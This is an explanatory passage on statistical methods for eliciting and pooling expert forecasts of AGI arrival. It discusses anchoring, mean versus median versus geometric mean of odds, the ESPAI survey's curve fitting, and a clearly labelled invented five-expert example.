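That gives about May 2028. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest possible uplift. It came from a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards. Responses to a survey of Anthropic's employees had averaged 4. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. A forecaster who saw only one of those uplifts before choosing their own could easily choose a value closer to it.

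The group found that three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. Agreement between three independent forecasts would be a stronger reason, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did see the simple uplift model's results before setting the uplift inputs.

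The forecasters also adjust the model's output by judgement. In an earlier comparison, the AI Futures Project described the biggest remaining difference between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's overall views as "vibes-level", meaning it was a matter of intuition. Publishing the model's date and the adjusted date separately lets readers see how much intuition changed the date. Modellers could reduce anchoring on a preferred date by committing to their inputs in writing before running the model, or by having other people choose them.

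### Averages, medians and odds

However an organiser obtains the individual forecasts, combining them requires another choice. The mean of probabilities adds the forecasts for a given year and divides by their number. The median takes the middle one. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back. For forecasts of 1% and 10%:

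√(1/99 × 1/9) ≈ 0.0335, and 0.0335 / 1.0335 ≈ 3.2%

Adamczewski uses this pair, and another in which 0.1% replaces 1%, to show how differently the methods treat extreme forecasts. With only two forecasts, the median is the same as the mean, so the table adds a third forecast of 40% to separate them:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
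| 0.1%, 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 10%, 40% | 17.0% | 10% | 8.3% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 40% | 16.7% | 10% | 4.0% |

Lowering the lowest of three forecasts from 1% to 0.1% hardly changes the mean and doesn't change the median, but it greatly reduces the geometric mean of odds. This sensitivity helps if the expert who gave 0.1% has good evidence that the event is so unlikely, but hurts if they are overconfident or simply chose a small number.

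The geometric mean also fails when someone answers 0%, because a single zero makes the result zero whatever the other answers are. Many ESPAI respondents gave 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski couldn't use this method on the survey directly. Capping extreme answers solves the problem, but the result then depends heavily on where the caps are set. The ordinary mean gave roughly the same curves as a geometric mean that treated answers below about 10% as 10% and those above about 90% as 90%.

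An organiser can also average dates instead of probabilities. Suppose one expert is nearly sure that AGI will arrive around 2030 and another that it will arrive around 2070. Averaging their dates gives a narrow curve around 2050, when neither expects it. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance by the early 2030s that stays near 50% until the late 2060s, which keeps the disagreement visible. IDEA usually averages the experts' limits and best guesses because this is simple, but its guide cites large tests in which this did worse than averaging whole probability curves. Because ESPAI's dates are open-ended, a few enormous answers would dominate the mean. The median avoids that problem and gives the same curve whether one takes it across dates or across probabilities.

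Adamczewski merged the ESPAI answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), took medians instead of means, and used more flexible curves. The resulting curve reaches 50% in 2073, compared with the published 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

Merging the questions caused most of the difference from the published dates. When Adamczewski applied the new methods to HLMI and FAOL separately, the 50% dates stayed close to the published ones. The merged date of 2073 combines two inconsistent sets of answers and gives them equal weight, although more than twice as many people answered about HLMI. Weighting every answer equally would have given HLMI over two-thirds of the weight and probably made the merged date earlier.

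Taking medians mainly narrowed the spread. The merged curve goes from 20% in 2048 to 80% in 2103, a span of 55 years, while the published HLMI curve takes 79 years, from 2031 to 2110. A minority who expect HLMI very soon raise the mean at early dates, and a minority who think it may never come lower it at late dates. The median doesn't depend on how extreme these forecasts are, so its curve is steeper. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement, and the steeper curve could easily make readers think the experts agree more than they do. A quarter of the individual forecasts for 2048 were below 1%, and another quarter were above 60%.

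### From three answers to a curve

ESPAI's organisers had to fit a full curve to each respondent's answers before they could average the answers, because people had been asked about different years and probabilities. They used the gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves for quantities that can't be negative, such as waiting times. Each respondent gave three points, but a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, its shape and scale, so it can usually match only two of the points exactly.

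The organisers chose the gamma curve with the smallest total squared error in probability. This treats a miss of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere, although moving from 94% to 99% is a much larger change of opinion than moving from 50% to 55%. Adamczewski found that when the three answers didn't fit a gamma curve, the method often matched two of them and gave almost no weight to the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave FAOL or another milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance above 99.9%, which multiplied the respondent's odds by 777.

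More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor by this standard, but replacing them with curves that passed through all three points hardly changed the combined result, because most fits were acceptable. Curve fitting is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a particular respondent believed, or who relies on a handful of experts, but it doesn't explain the difference between 2047 and 2073.

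### An AGI forecast from definition to curve

Suppose an organiser wants a new AGI forecast in early 2027 and recruits five experts. All the answers below are invented.

The organiser first defines the arrival of AGI as the first year in which a commercial system can do at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation as well as a typical professional, at no greater cost. A named panel will judge when this happened and may later change its answer to an earlier year, so that slow recognition doesn't push the forecast later. The experts must allow for wars, bans and shortages in their estimates. In 2026, the AI Futures Project found that its own forecasters hadn't agreed on whether to do this. Two outside specialists check the questions for ambiguity, and the experts practise on a question that isn't about AI.

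Each expert then answers privately, without seeing any published forecast. They give the earliest and latest plausible years first, then the year by which AGI is as likely as not. After some unrelated questions, they give the chance of AGI by 2030, 2035, 2045, 2065 and 2100. Half the panel, chosen at random, get the probability questions first. These are some of the first answers:

| Expert | 50% date | Chance by 2045 |
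|---|---|---|
| Laboratory researcher | 2033 | 80% |
| Chip engineer | 2037 | 70% |
| Economist | 2040 | 35% |
| Psychologist | 2061 | 30% |
| Historian of technology | 2095 | 10% |

The economist gives a 50% chance by 2040 but only a 35% chance by 2045, which is inconsistent. The organiser asks about this privately without suggesting which answer to change. The economist explains that they assumed steady investment for the first answer but allowed for a financial crash in the second. Since the definition includes crashes, the economist moves the 50% date to 2049 and raises the chance by 2045 to 45%.

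Next, the organiser shows everyone the anonymous answers, the waiting times for earlier research goals, and the record of AI forecasts since 2024. The experts write down why AGI should be faster or slower than those cases, then discuss their reasons. The historian had not known how quickly AI had solved open mathematical problems. The psychologist points out that the definition covers every non-physical occupation, including those where nobody can easily check the work, and the chip engineer becomes a little less confident. All five then answer again in private:

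| | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 2065 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory researcher | 30% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Chip engineer | 15% | 40% | 65% | 85% | 95% |
| Economist | 5% | 20% | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| Psychologist | 2% | 10% | 30% | 55% | 80% |
| Historian of technology | 1% | 5% | 15% | 35% | 60% |
| **Mean** | 11% | 27% | 47% | 67% | 84% |
| **Median** | 5% | 20% | 45% | 70% | 90% |
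| **Geometric mean of odds** | 6% | 21% | 46% | 71% | 88% |

If each expert gives five points, the organiser can join the points with straight lines instead of fitting a gamma curve. The combined chance of AGI reaches 50% in 2048 with the mean or the geometric mean of odds, and in 2049 with the median. The methods differ more for early dates, and the chance of AGI by 2030 is twice as high with the mean as with the median.

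Before seeing any answers, the organiser had decided to publish the equally weighted mean. The experts also answered ten test questions about developments due by the end of 2027, so the organiser can calculate Cooke's weights in 2028 and publish a second curve beside the first.

The published chart shows the mean as a thick line and the five experts' curves as thin ones. Its caption gives the definition, the month the experts answered, and the chances by 2035 (27%) and 2065 (67%) rather than only the 50% date. A table underneath gives the first-round answers and shows that the economist's date moved by nine years after a question about format, and the historian's by about nine after the discussion.
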